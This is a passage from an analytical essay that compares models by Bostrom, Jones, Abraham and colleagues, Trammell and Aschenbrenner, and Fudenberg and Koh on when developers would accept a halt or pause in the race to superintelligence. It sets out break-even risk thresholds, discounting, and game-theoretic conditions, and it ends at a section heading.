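Extra years may also matter less the more of them one already has. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He represents this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, where 0 would mean that every year counts the same. In the go/no-go model, this lowers the break-even only from 97 to 93 percent. With this curvature, a person could still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for a doubled lifespan, so it captures only part of most people's caution about such gambles.

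### When the prize is wealth

A developer may expect AI to make people much richer without making them live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how great a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. His answer depends mainly on a parameter called γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

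Jones gives death a value of zero and sets the scale with a common American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's average consumption. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and would be worth 7 with infinite consumption. Someone offered an immediate jump to infinite consumption would gain 1 unit or lose 6, so they would accept a risk of death of up to one in seven, or 14 percent. Jones's cutoff for this case is 7.1 percent because he assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and over time this growth provides half of the gain without any risk.

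He calculates cutoffs for two kinds of success. In one, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and in the other, which he calls a singularity, it immediately delivers infinite consumption. He then repeats both calculations assuming AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
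|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

None of the twelve cutoffs lies between 10 and 25 percent, so a developer with any of these sets of values would make the same choice at an estimate of 10 percent as at 25. If two such developers had estimates in that range and disagreed about a permanent halt, they would have to disagree about γ or about longer lives.

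Longer lives raise the cutoffs so much because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. An extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does when γ is 2 or 3. Smaller medical gains would bring a developer into the range where the estimate matters. If γ is 2 and growth rises to 10 percent, Jones's formula gives a cutoff between 10 and 25 percent when AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to between 112 and 171.

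These cutoffs are for people with average American consumption. Jones notes that when γ is 1 or more, a year of life is worth more to the rich, relative to their consumption, so they should be less willing to gamble. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6.9 out of a possible 7 to someone who consumes ten times the average, so even infinite wealth would add only 0.1. The loss from catastrophe would be 69 times as large as that gain, so the person would refuse any risk above 1.4 percent. The leaders of AI companies are mostly richer than this, so if they race for the sake of consumption alone, they must have a much lower γ. Jones (2025) asks in passing whether entrepreneurs are perhaps "not very risk averse", in lecture slides that repeat his result for logarithmic utility.

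The figures for ordinary people support more caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI would be worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing.

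The tolerance for risk under logarithmic utility also depends on what the world would look like without AI. In a simpler model, Jones lets society run an AI that adds 10 percent to consumption each year, at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and then switch it off, after which growth stops. With logarithmic utility, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on, because a 2 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 12 percent of consumption, more than the 10 percent the AI adds.

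Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that summarises and extends Jones's paper, drops the assumption that growth stops. If the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year without the AI, the best running time in the nearly logarithmic case falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from about 31 percent to about 14. Someone who thinks a permanent halt would leave ordinary growth intact should therefore be more willing to accept one than someone who expects stagnation.

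### Why selfish actors accept more danger than humanity should

The comparison so far has been between launching and never launching. Bostrom cites an earlier model in which the actor can instead wait while safety work makes a launch less dangerous. Waiting is also risky, because each year brings some chance of a different disaster, such as a nuclear war. The actor cares only about getting safely through both dangers, since the future afterwards is so valuable that nothing before it matters by comparison.

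Let h be the yearly background risk and k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the danger of a launch, q. Waiting a little longer reduces that danger at a rate of kq. It also risks losing, at a rate of h(1 − q), a future that an immediate launch would have secured. These are equal when:

q = h / (h + k)

The actor should wait while the danger is above this value and launch when the danger falls to it. If the background risk of human extinction is 0.1 percent a year and safety work reduces the danger of a launch by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the danger has fallen to about 1 percent.

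Selfish actors have a higher background risk than humanity does, because many things could destroy them without destroying humanity. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a war should launch once the danger from the AI system falls to 9 percent. An individual with 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 percent, and should launch once the danger falls to 20 percent. If the danger is 15 percent today, the individual would launch now, the government would wait 5 years, and humanity would do best to wait about 27. All three cases assume the system is equally dangerous and becoming safer at the same rate.

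Safety research can backfire for the same reason. If the government is holding back because the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent, a technique that cuts the risk to 5 percent will lead it to launch, even though humanity should still wait. The technique does harm only if something else would have kept the government waiting until the risk was below 5 percent. Otherwise, the government would have launched without the technique at a 9 percent risk.

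Every actor in this model eventually launches, however dangerous the system is at the start, because a constant background risk would destroy any actor that waited forever.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers utilitarians who want as many worthwhile lives as possible, regardless of when they are lived. He estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars and could support about 10 billion biological humans around each one. Every second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives, and far more if computers could run human minds.

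Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

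A developer with these values would agree to a pause that lowered its estimate from 15 to 14 percent. But if humanity can't settle the galaxy without superintelligence, a permanent halt would lose almost as much as extinction, and the developer would prefer even a very dangerous race. Suppose that a world without superintelligence could achieve a fraction f of what a world with it could achieve, and that extinction is worth nothing. The developer then prefers a permanent halt only if its estimate q is greater than 1 − f. At an estimate of 25 percent, f must be above 75 percent, and at 10 percent, above 90 percent. According to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a global ban of unlimited duration, still seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

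Concern for future generations doesn't always make people more cautious in Jones's model either. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the highest acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises that cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations benefit from longer lives. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the population. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. This reasoning counts a larger population as a gain and assumes that only AI can bring it. Someone who thinks humanity could prosper for millions of years without AI would have much more to lose from extinction.

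Most people are somewhere between complete selfishness and complete impartiality. Suppose a developer with 40 years left expects to live 1,400 more after a safe launch, but also values humanity's survival, which either a halt or a safe race would preserve. With discounting at 3 percent, their break-even risk is 44 percent if they care only about themselves. It falls to 25 percent if they value humanity's survival 1.4 times as much as the rest of their own life, and to 10 percent at about 6 times as much. Without discounting, they would have to value it about 100 and 300 times as much to reach the same two levels. A fairly small concern for other people can therefore reverse the preference of a developer who discounts the future, but not of one who values all 1,400 years equally.

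### The dispute over Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström is alarmed that Bostrom, who helped found the tradition of counting future people, now counts only the living. The change is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom's 2003 article had already considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. He concluded that such a person should value speed and weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age. The 2026 model quantifies this tradeoff.

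Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, an argument that makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Bostrom could answer any critic by saying that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. He said something like this in the online discussion of his paper. He wrote that he would not defend the view as the correct one, but that it could be part of a more plausible mixture, and that his earlier papers had worked out the opposite view in the same way. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But Bostrom also advises in the paper moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it, and readers could easily take that advice as his overall judgement.

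Critics in that discussion doubted that anyone should base public decisions only on the interests of the living. Bostrom replied that voters and governments come closer to doing this than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend little on the distant future and leave it large debts. The critics pointed to climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste, and argued that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. I find the critics more convincing, because even a modest concern for humanity's survival would lead a developer who discounts the future to reject a 25 percent risk.

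Another objection is that Bostrom counts only years of life and their quality as benefits, while Häggström thinks most people also care about much else. He suggests asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. He expects most of them to find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. Someone who refused a 1 percent risk would have to think death at least 99 times as bad as the longer life is good. Häggström offers no survey, and people may answer a strange question cautiously without having such extreme values. Still, if he is right, the average person would favour a halt at any estimate from 10 to 25 percent.

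Bostrom mentions in a footnote that one could read his risk of extinction as the expected share of the population that dies. A reader objected that his model would then favour killing 97 percent of humanity for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. The reader thought this horrible and Bostrom's gamble even worse, because the surviving 3 percent could rebuild civilisation, while nobody could after extinction. Bostrom answered that killing people at random is not morally the same as allowing technological progress to continue, and that the certain killing would have a very unequal outcome. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that people who see a difference might choose lower cutoffs.

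Other readers questioned the sizes of the loss and the prize. A catastrophe could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and this would raise the loss above 40 years. But if the prize is 1,360 undiscounted years, a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent prefers a halt only if the loss exceeds 4,080 years. Discounting at 3 percent reduces the prize to about 14 years, and the loss then has to exceed only 43.

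The world without superintelligence might also be better than Bostrom assumes. Ordinary medicine might lengthen lives, and future doctors might revive people whose brains had been preserved. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer, but he considers the social obstacles to brain preservation formidable and notes that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. Without discounting, a developer who expected 100 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it would still break even at a 93 percent chance of catastrophe. With a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even chance would fall from 44 to 23 percent, within the range where the developer's estimate matters.

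### Risks that others bear

A developer may conclude from any of these calculations that the race is worth the danger, but billions of other people would face the same danger without having agreed to it. They may be younger, value the benefits less or think the risk is much higher. Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree. He considers it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

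Bostrom might answer that a halt also puts people at risk without their consent, since those who would have lived longer with superintelligence die sooner without it. By his count, 170,000 people die every day. This reply is stronger against a ban that most people oppose than against Häggström's proposal, which would let a majority that wanted superintelligence have it.

A lack of consent doesn't change how bad catastrophe would be for the developer, so it affects the preference condition only if the developer minds imposing the risk. If its rival is already racing and the danger is the same whether or not it joins in, fear of catastrophe gives the developer no reason to hold back. An unwillingness to endanger others can still stop it from racing, because by holding back it avoids being the one who endangers them.

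In the earlier worked example, the developer that put the danger at 15 percent was in a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 2.5, R at 0, P at −0.9 and S at −4.3. If it also subtracts 3 from its payoffs for racing because racing exposes people to a risk they haven't accepted, whether or not the catastrophe happens, T falls to −0.5 and P to −3.9, while R and S stay the same. The game is then an assurance game. If it subtracts more than 3.4, racing is worse than restraint even against a rival that races.

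## What delay costs and what it buys

A developer that rejects a permanent halt may still accept a pause, because a pause only delays the prize. Whether it accepts depends on how much safer the technology becomes during the pause and how much the developer minds waiting. In this section, restraint means that all developers wait d years and then go ahead at a risk of q′, instead of racing today at a risk of q.

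### A formula for delay

Setting the value of catastrophe at 0 makes the arithmetic easier. Let v be the value of life without advanced AI, and B the value of a safe success, averaged over winning and losing. In the earlier example, a halt was worth 0, a race that ended safely was worth 6 on average, and catastrophe was worth −40. Adding 40 to every number gives v = 40 and B = 46, with a win at 50 and a rival's win at 42. This doesn't change the developer's preferences, which depend only on the differences between payoffs.

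Racing now is worth (1 − q)B. Under a delay, the developer has d years of life without advanced AI and then takes the gamble at the new risk. At a discount rate of r, the later gamble keeps a share e^(−rd) of its value, and the years of waiting contribute the remaining share of v. The developer prefers the delay when:

e^(−rd)(1 − q′)B + (1 − e^(−rd))v > (1 − q)B

Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, and the developer discounts at 5 percent a year. Developing AI after the pause is worth 0.95 × 46, or 43.7, and gets a weight of 0.78. The waiting years are worth 40 and get a weight of 0.22. The pause is therefore worth 42.9, compared with 41.4 for racing now and 40 for a permanent halt, so this developer would welcome the pause but refuse a permanent ban.

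The left side of the formula is a weighted average of the value of a later gamble and v, the value of life without advanced AI. A longer delay or a higher discount rate only moves weight from the gamble to v. If v is at least (1 − q)B and the delay does not raise the risk, both parts of the average are worth at least as much as racing now. Any delay is then at least as good as racing, at any discount rate, and better if the risk falls at all.

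When v is at least (1 − q)B, the developer likes a permanent halt at least as much as a race. Impatience therefore matters only to a developer that would rather race now than never build. In the example, a developer that puts the risk above 13 percent will accept any pause that doesn't add danger, however impatient it is. A developer that puts the risk at 10 percent would wait up to about 19 years to cut it to 5 percent if its discount rate is 5 percent, but only about 5 years if its discount rate is 20 percent.

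### A developer that has no use for a world without AI

The strictest test of a pause is a developer for whom v = 0, so that life without advanced AI is worth no more than catastrophe. Few people feel this way, but an organisation that exists only to build AGI might come close. The longest delay it would accept is:

d = (1/r) × ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

| Fall in risk | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
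| 25% to 10% | 9.1 years | 3.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 25% to 0 | 14.4 years | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10% to 5% | 2.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10% to 0 | 5.3 years | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, a developer that estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe won't wait much more than two years, even if waiting would eliminate the risk. If it had the values in the earlier example, it would accept a 19-year pause to cut the risk to 5 percent. In this case, how long it will wait depends more on how much it likes the world as it is than on any plausible difference in the discount rate.

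If the risk doesn't fall during the pause, a developer that would rather gamble than never build gains nothing by waiting. With v = 0 and a 5 percent discount rate, each year of delay reduces the value of the race to that developer by about 5 percent. A developer that prefers a halt gains from such a pause, but only because it postpones a gamble it would rather not take.

The formula also assumes that any catastrophe would happen at launch. If profits come first and the catastrophe years later, discounting further favours racing by reducing the weight of the catastrophe. A loss of 40 in ten years' time counts as about 24 at a discount rate of 5 percent and about 5 at 20 percent.

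### How a delay changes the game

A delay that makes AI safer raises R and does not change T, P or S. The table compares a permanent halt with a five-year pause that lowers the risk to 5 percent, using a 5 percent discount rate.

| Risk if they race now | T | P | R with a halt | Game | R with the pause | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.0 | 41.4 | 40 | Deadlock | 42.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
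| 15% | 42.5 | 39.1 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma | 42.9 | Assurance game |
| 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 40 | Assurance game | 42.9 | Assurance game |

A developer that would cheat on a ban may still keep to a pause, because it gains less by cheating. At 15 percent, however, the margin is thin and depends on what happens when the pause ends. If the developers then race as hard as they would have before, q′ is the danger of that later race, and it may not be much lower than q. An agreement to pause helps most when it also covers how the developers proceed afterwards.

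### Bostrom's timing models

The 5 percent in these examples is an assumption. Bostrom replaces it with a rate of safety progress and asks when a person who considers only their own life would want superintelligence. His go/no-go model, the one with the 97 percent figure, does not include the option to wait, but his other models do.

As before, the person's yearly chance of death is 2.5 percent before a launch (h₀) and about 0.07 percent after a safe one (h₁). His formula for the value of launching after a delay has the same form as the one above, but with r + h₀ in place of r. The added h₀ makes delay worse for him because he may die while waiting.

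Let k again be the yearly rate of safety progress. One more year of waiting gives the person another year of ordinary life and a safer launch. It also puts off the much longer life that a successful launch would bring, with some chance that they die before they get there. The gains and costs balance when the danger has fallen to:

(h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ + r + k)

The person should wait while the danger is above this threshold and launch once it isn't. With no discounting and no deaths after launch, the formula reduces to h/(h + k), the earlier rule for an actor that cares only about getting through safely.

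Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of danger and progress. These are his results for a starting risk of 20 percent:

| Yearly fall in the danger | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 5% discount rate | 3%, and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | launch now |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
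| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. Even then the delay is short, at least at a 3 percent discount rate and if only the length of life changes. Under those assumptions, for any steady rate of progress, his formula gives a best delay of at most about 1.7 years for a starting risk of 10 percent, 3.7 years for 20 percent, and 5 years for 25 percent.

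A higher discount rate makes people wait longer in the first three columns because the prize there consists only of extra years. As in the go/no-go model, discounting shrinks the value of those years far more than that of the next 40. If life also becomes much better straight after the launch, a higher discount rate has the opposite effect. When safety improves by 10 percent a year and life becomes twice as good, increasing the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent raises the risk at which the person would launch from 22 to 28 percent. When life only gets longer, the same change lowers that risk from 17 to 13 percent.

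With a starting risk of 20 percent, 10 percent yearly progress and a 3 percent discount rate, the best delay is 2.6 years, but any delay up to almost 6 years is better than launching at once. The preference condition therefore holds even for a treaty more than twice as long as the ideal one. However, even the best delay adds only about 4 months to an expected 26 discounted years of life, so a modest extra prize for winning the race could outweigh that gain.

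With a starting risk of 10 percent and the same rate of progress, the danger is already low enough that the person would launch without any pause. At 25 percent, they would want a pause of nearly 5 years. If safety work instead halves the danger each year, people with starting risks anywhere from 10 to 25 percent would wait between about 1.6 and 3 years. Two developers who agree about the danger today can therefore disagree about a pause if one expects less from safety research.

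As in the go/no-go model, any concern for humanity's survival would make these people more cautious, and their best delays longer.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work probably won't proceed at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has AGI yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In Phase 2, AGI exists but isn't yet widely deployed, so researchers can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work.

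He assumes this brings a burst of progress. The danger falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year for another year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A starting risk of 20 percent would drop to about 14 percent in the first 3.6 months and to about 10.5 percent a year later. The next five years, at 5 percent a year, would lower it only to about 8 percent.

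The best pause is therefore short. If AGI were available today with a risk of 20 percent, the best pause would last 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If AGI is ten years away, safety work will already have reduced the danger by then, and the best pause is only 3.6 months.

Bostrom also lets the person choose how fast AGI arrives. If the starting risk is 20 percent, then in each of his six scenarios where AGI is 5, 10 or 20 years away, the person would bring it forward to the present and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People with these values would oppose an agreement to slow down AI research today, but support one to pause at the last moment.

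I doubt that this is practical advice for developers in a race, for two reasons. First, the burst of progress is an assumption, and no one has had an AGI on which to measure it. If having the real system helped less than Bostrom supposes, developers would have less reason to hurry towards it. Second, the pause would come when cheating is most tempting, since every developer near the finish could launch within weeks. Bostrom thinks that a leader could use up its own lead on safety, but notes that any current lead is only "a small number of months". That might cover the 3.6 months of fastest progress, but not the year that follows. A longer pause would need the rivals to agree.

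Waiting can also show how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the person doesn't know the initial risk, which could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and learns about it from tests that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The person can launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average delay from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another they shorten the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The person is better off both times. The gain is at most 3.6 percent in any scenario, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are rare and crude. It also depends on developers acting on the results, which a race makes less likely.

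### What developers earn while they hold back

Developers earn money and influence from their existing AI systems before anyone reaches AGI, and holding back may reduce these returns. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model such interim returns in a race between two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

In the basic game, each country develops AI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so gets a payoff of W while the other gets L. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger. The countries are equally likely to be first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is below one half.

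In this game the countries share the same prize whether they both hold back or both accelerate, so R exceeds P by exactly c and the preference condition holds by assumption. The assurance condition holds if c is greater than (0.5 − x)(W − L), the value of a head start. With W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.1, a head start is worth 3.2. If c is 2, as it would be for an added 5 percent chance of a loss of 40, the assurance condition fails and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

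Abraham and colleagues then repeat the game. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability a. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect an interim return and play again. The expected number of rounds before AGI arrives is N = (1 − a)/a, so a one in five chance per round means an average of four rounds of interim returns. Let g_R be the return per round when both hold back, g_P the return when both accelerate, and g_T the return for a country that accelerates alone. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, the difference between joint restraint and joint acceleration is:

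R − P = c + N(g_R − g_P)

The preference condition can fail if joint acceleration earns each country 0.5 more per round than joint restraint, perhaps because better models bring in more revenue. With c at 2, the countries are indifferent if they expect four rounds before AGI. If they expect nine, R is 2.5 lower than P and both would rather race. If they expect only one, R is 1.5 higher than P and both would rather hold back. Developers that make money from racing should be more willing to hold back together when they think AGI is close, because they have fewer years of extra profit to give up.

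The assurance condition is similar in form. Restraint is the best reply to restraint when the value of a head start, minus c, is less than N(g_R − g_T). Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round as one factor that makes cooperation easier. That is true if holding back earns more per round than accelerating alone. If accelerating alone earns more, which seems more likely for a company whose customers want the best model, a low chance of AGI in each round makes cooperation harder.

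Countries that can watch each other have another way to cooperate. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A cheater then enjoys its head start for only one round. If interim returns are the same at either pace, restraint is stable when:

c > a(0.5 − x)(W − L)

With the numbers above, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any given round is below 62.5 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, a head start is worth only 0.64 to the cheater, far less than the 2 it loses by cheating. Beliefs about timing matter because a country that expects AGI to arrive before its rival can respond has no reason to fear retaliation. A round lasts as long as it takes to detect cheating and react to it, so faster detection lowers the chance that AGI arrives within a round, just as a later arrival date would.

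In this model, AGI is equally likely to arrive whether or not the countries accelerate. Restraint therefore does not delay AGI, and the model leaves out the main cost of delay in the earlier formula. The cost c is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and the countries agree on its size. Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing several of these assumptions in later work.

### Dangers that continue during a pause

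A pause also leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers, some of which advanced AI might remove. Economists divide existential risks into two kinds. Goff (2025) explains that a state risk is present for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, while a transition risk comes from the invention of a new technology and disappears once it is established. Nuclear war is a state risk for a world with nuclear arsenals, and losing control of the first superintelligence would be a transition risk.

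Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. Further progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high. In the 2024 version, they stress that faster progress means less time at each technology level. At a constant 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, a dangerous stage carries a total risk of about 39 percent if it lasts 50 years and about 22 percent if faster progress shortens it to 25.

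This argument doesn't apply to transition risks in the same way. A passage from their paper, reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, considers dangerous experiments that a civilisation will eventually run. Running them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent times the square of the number of experiments that year. Ten experiments then carry a total risk of about 1 percent at one a year and about 2 percent at two a year, even though the faster schedule takes half the time.

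If the danger of AI is a transition risk, a pause lowers it only if developers learn something useful in the meantime or go through the transition more slowly when it comes. Otherwise q′ equals q. State risks make waiting less attractive, just as a higher discount rate would. For the developer with v = 0 and a discount rate of 2 percent, a cut in risk from 25 to 10 percent justified a delay of up to 9.1 years. That limit falls to 8.7 years if other dangers would destroy everything the developer values with a probability of 0.1 percent a year, and to 6.1 years if the probability is 1 percent a year.

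Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result also gives less support for racing to AGI than it appears to, because it concerns an acceleration of all technology together. An AI race speeds up one technology and may not speed up the work on controlling it as much. Goff adds that, in their model of state risk, acceleration generally lowers the long-run risk but may raise it in the short run and reduce civilisation's life expectancy. A developer who cares mostly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer to go slower.

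For someone who wants humanity to survive, whether delay is worthwhile depends on how the danger from AI compares with other dangers. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that delaying superintelligence could raise the risk from synthetic biology or molecular nanotechnology. It concludes that delay still tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others combined. The earlier comparison of selfish actors with humanity supports this. If a year's work would cut the danger from AI from 15 percent to 13.5 percent, waiting that year is worthwhile unless the other dangers exceed about 1.7 percent a year, which would be very high for a risk of human extinction.

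A pause might make the world more dangerous, because AI just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or could set off a major war. Bostrom models this danger by doubling everyone's yearly chance of death once AGI is possible. If AGI is available today and the starting risk is 20 percent, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. A medical breakthrough would lengthen it. If mortality fell at once to the level he expects after a safe launch, and the person discounted the future at 1.5 percent, the best pause would be 5 or 6 years, depending on how quickly safety work progressed.

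Impatience still matters only to developers who would rather gamble now than never build. The value of life without advanced AI, v, must already include the risk of destruction from other causes. A developer who prefers that life to a race, even with those risks counted, will also prefer to postpone the race. Someone who expects disaster without superintelligence will have a low v and will want only short pauses.

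### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. One of them, overhang, directly affects the formula. If developers stop training more capable systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, they will be able to make a sudden leap when the pause ends. The world would have had no practice with intermediate systems, so the launch could be more dangerous than if progress had continued steadily. In that case q′ would be higher than q.

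A developer that would rather race than halt should reject such a pause whatever its length, but others might accept one that is long enough. Suppose the developer with v = 40 and B = 46 puts the danger of a race at 25 percent, and overhang would raise this to 30 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it would reject a pause of less than 7 years, because it would soon face a worse gamble. It would accept a longer one, because the extra years of ordinary life would make up for the worse odds.

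An agreement can reduce the overhang by restricting what causes it. Yudkowsky and Soares want their global ban to cover the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. This is a good solution in principle, but it requires much more intrusive enforcement, and Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism. A brief pause once AGI exists would leave less time for hardware to accumulate, but developers would already be close to a dangerous launch.

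Bostrom also worries that a pause might only move the work elsewhere. Developers could continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift research from companies to the military. Such a pause could leave q′ as high as q or higher, while giving the least careful developers time to catch up. An international agreement with effective verification would avoid some of these problems, but Bostrom thinks a pause of that kind would be the most likely to become permanent.

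He suggests two ways that could happen without anyone intending it. People tend to put off an unpleasant risk each time the date arrives. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, and so always have a selfish reason to wait a few more decades, even as predecessors who made the same choice grow old.

For a developer that prefers a halt to a race, a pause that becomes permanent is no worse than racing. For other developers, the formula gives the highest chance of a permanent pause at which they should still accept one. The developer that estimates the risk at 10 percent valued a five-year pause at 42.9, racing at 41.4 and a permanent halt at 40, so it should accept the pause if the chance that the pause never ends is below about 51 percent. A developer for whom v = 0 would reject that pause even if it were certain to end on time.

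## When the developer counts only its profits

In a catastrophe, a person loses their life and a state loses its existence, but a company that maximises profit loses only its future profits. It has the least to lose, so it is a hard test for the preference condition. In this section, restraint means developing AI no faster than safety work allows, which delays development but does not halt it.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

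In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper shortly after several chief executives called for slower progress.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Racing means developing at speed 1. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit. The frontier is the capability of the leading firm.

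A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, and neither firm can affect it. If g is 0.5, a year of safety work makes half a year of full-speed development safe.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may rise as the frontier moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm is ahead. During a pause, existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up with them.

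Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate:

exp(αA − βB)

The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, advancing together at speed g along the threshold, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no danger. Development costs nothing. The discount rate r must be higher than α − β, or the profits from an endless safe race would have infinite value.

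### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. With current profits set at 1, joint pacing (R) and joint racing (P) are worth:

- R = 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- P = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The hazard adds to the discount rate in P because a profit that may never arrive is worth less. R is at least as large as P exactly when:

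λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the yearly profit growth the firms give up by pacing. The firms prefer joint pacing when the yearly risk of disaster exceeds that growth.

The discount rate does not affect the comparison. Suppose firms' profits grow at 10 percent a year if they race and 5 percent if they pace. After ten years, the racing firms' profits are about 1.65 times as large as the pacing firms'. If the hazard is 5 percent a year, the chance that the racing firms still exist is about 61 percent. Since 1.65 times 0.61 is about 1, racing and pacing have the same expected profit that year, and the same is true in every other year. Racing has the higher expected profit at every later date if the hazard is lower, and pacing does if the hazard is higher, so patient and impatient firms prefer the same option.

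If the hazard isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. The condition is then that the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

### Turning an estimate into a yearly hazard

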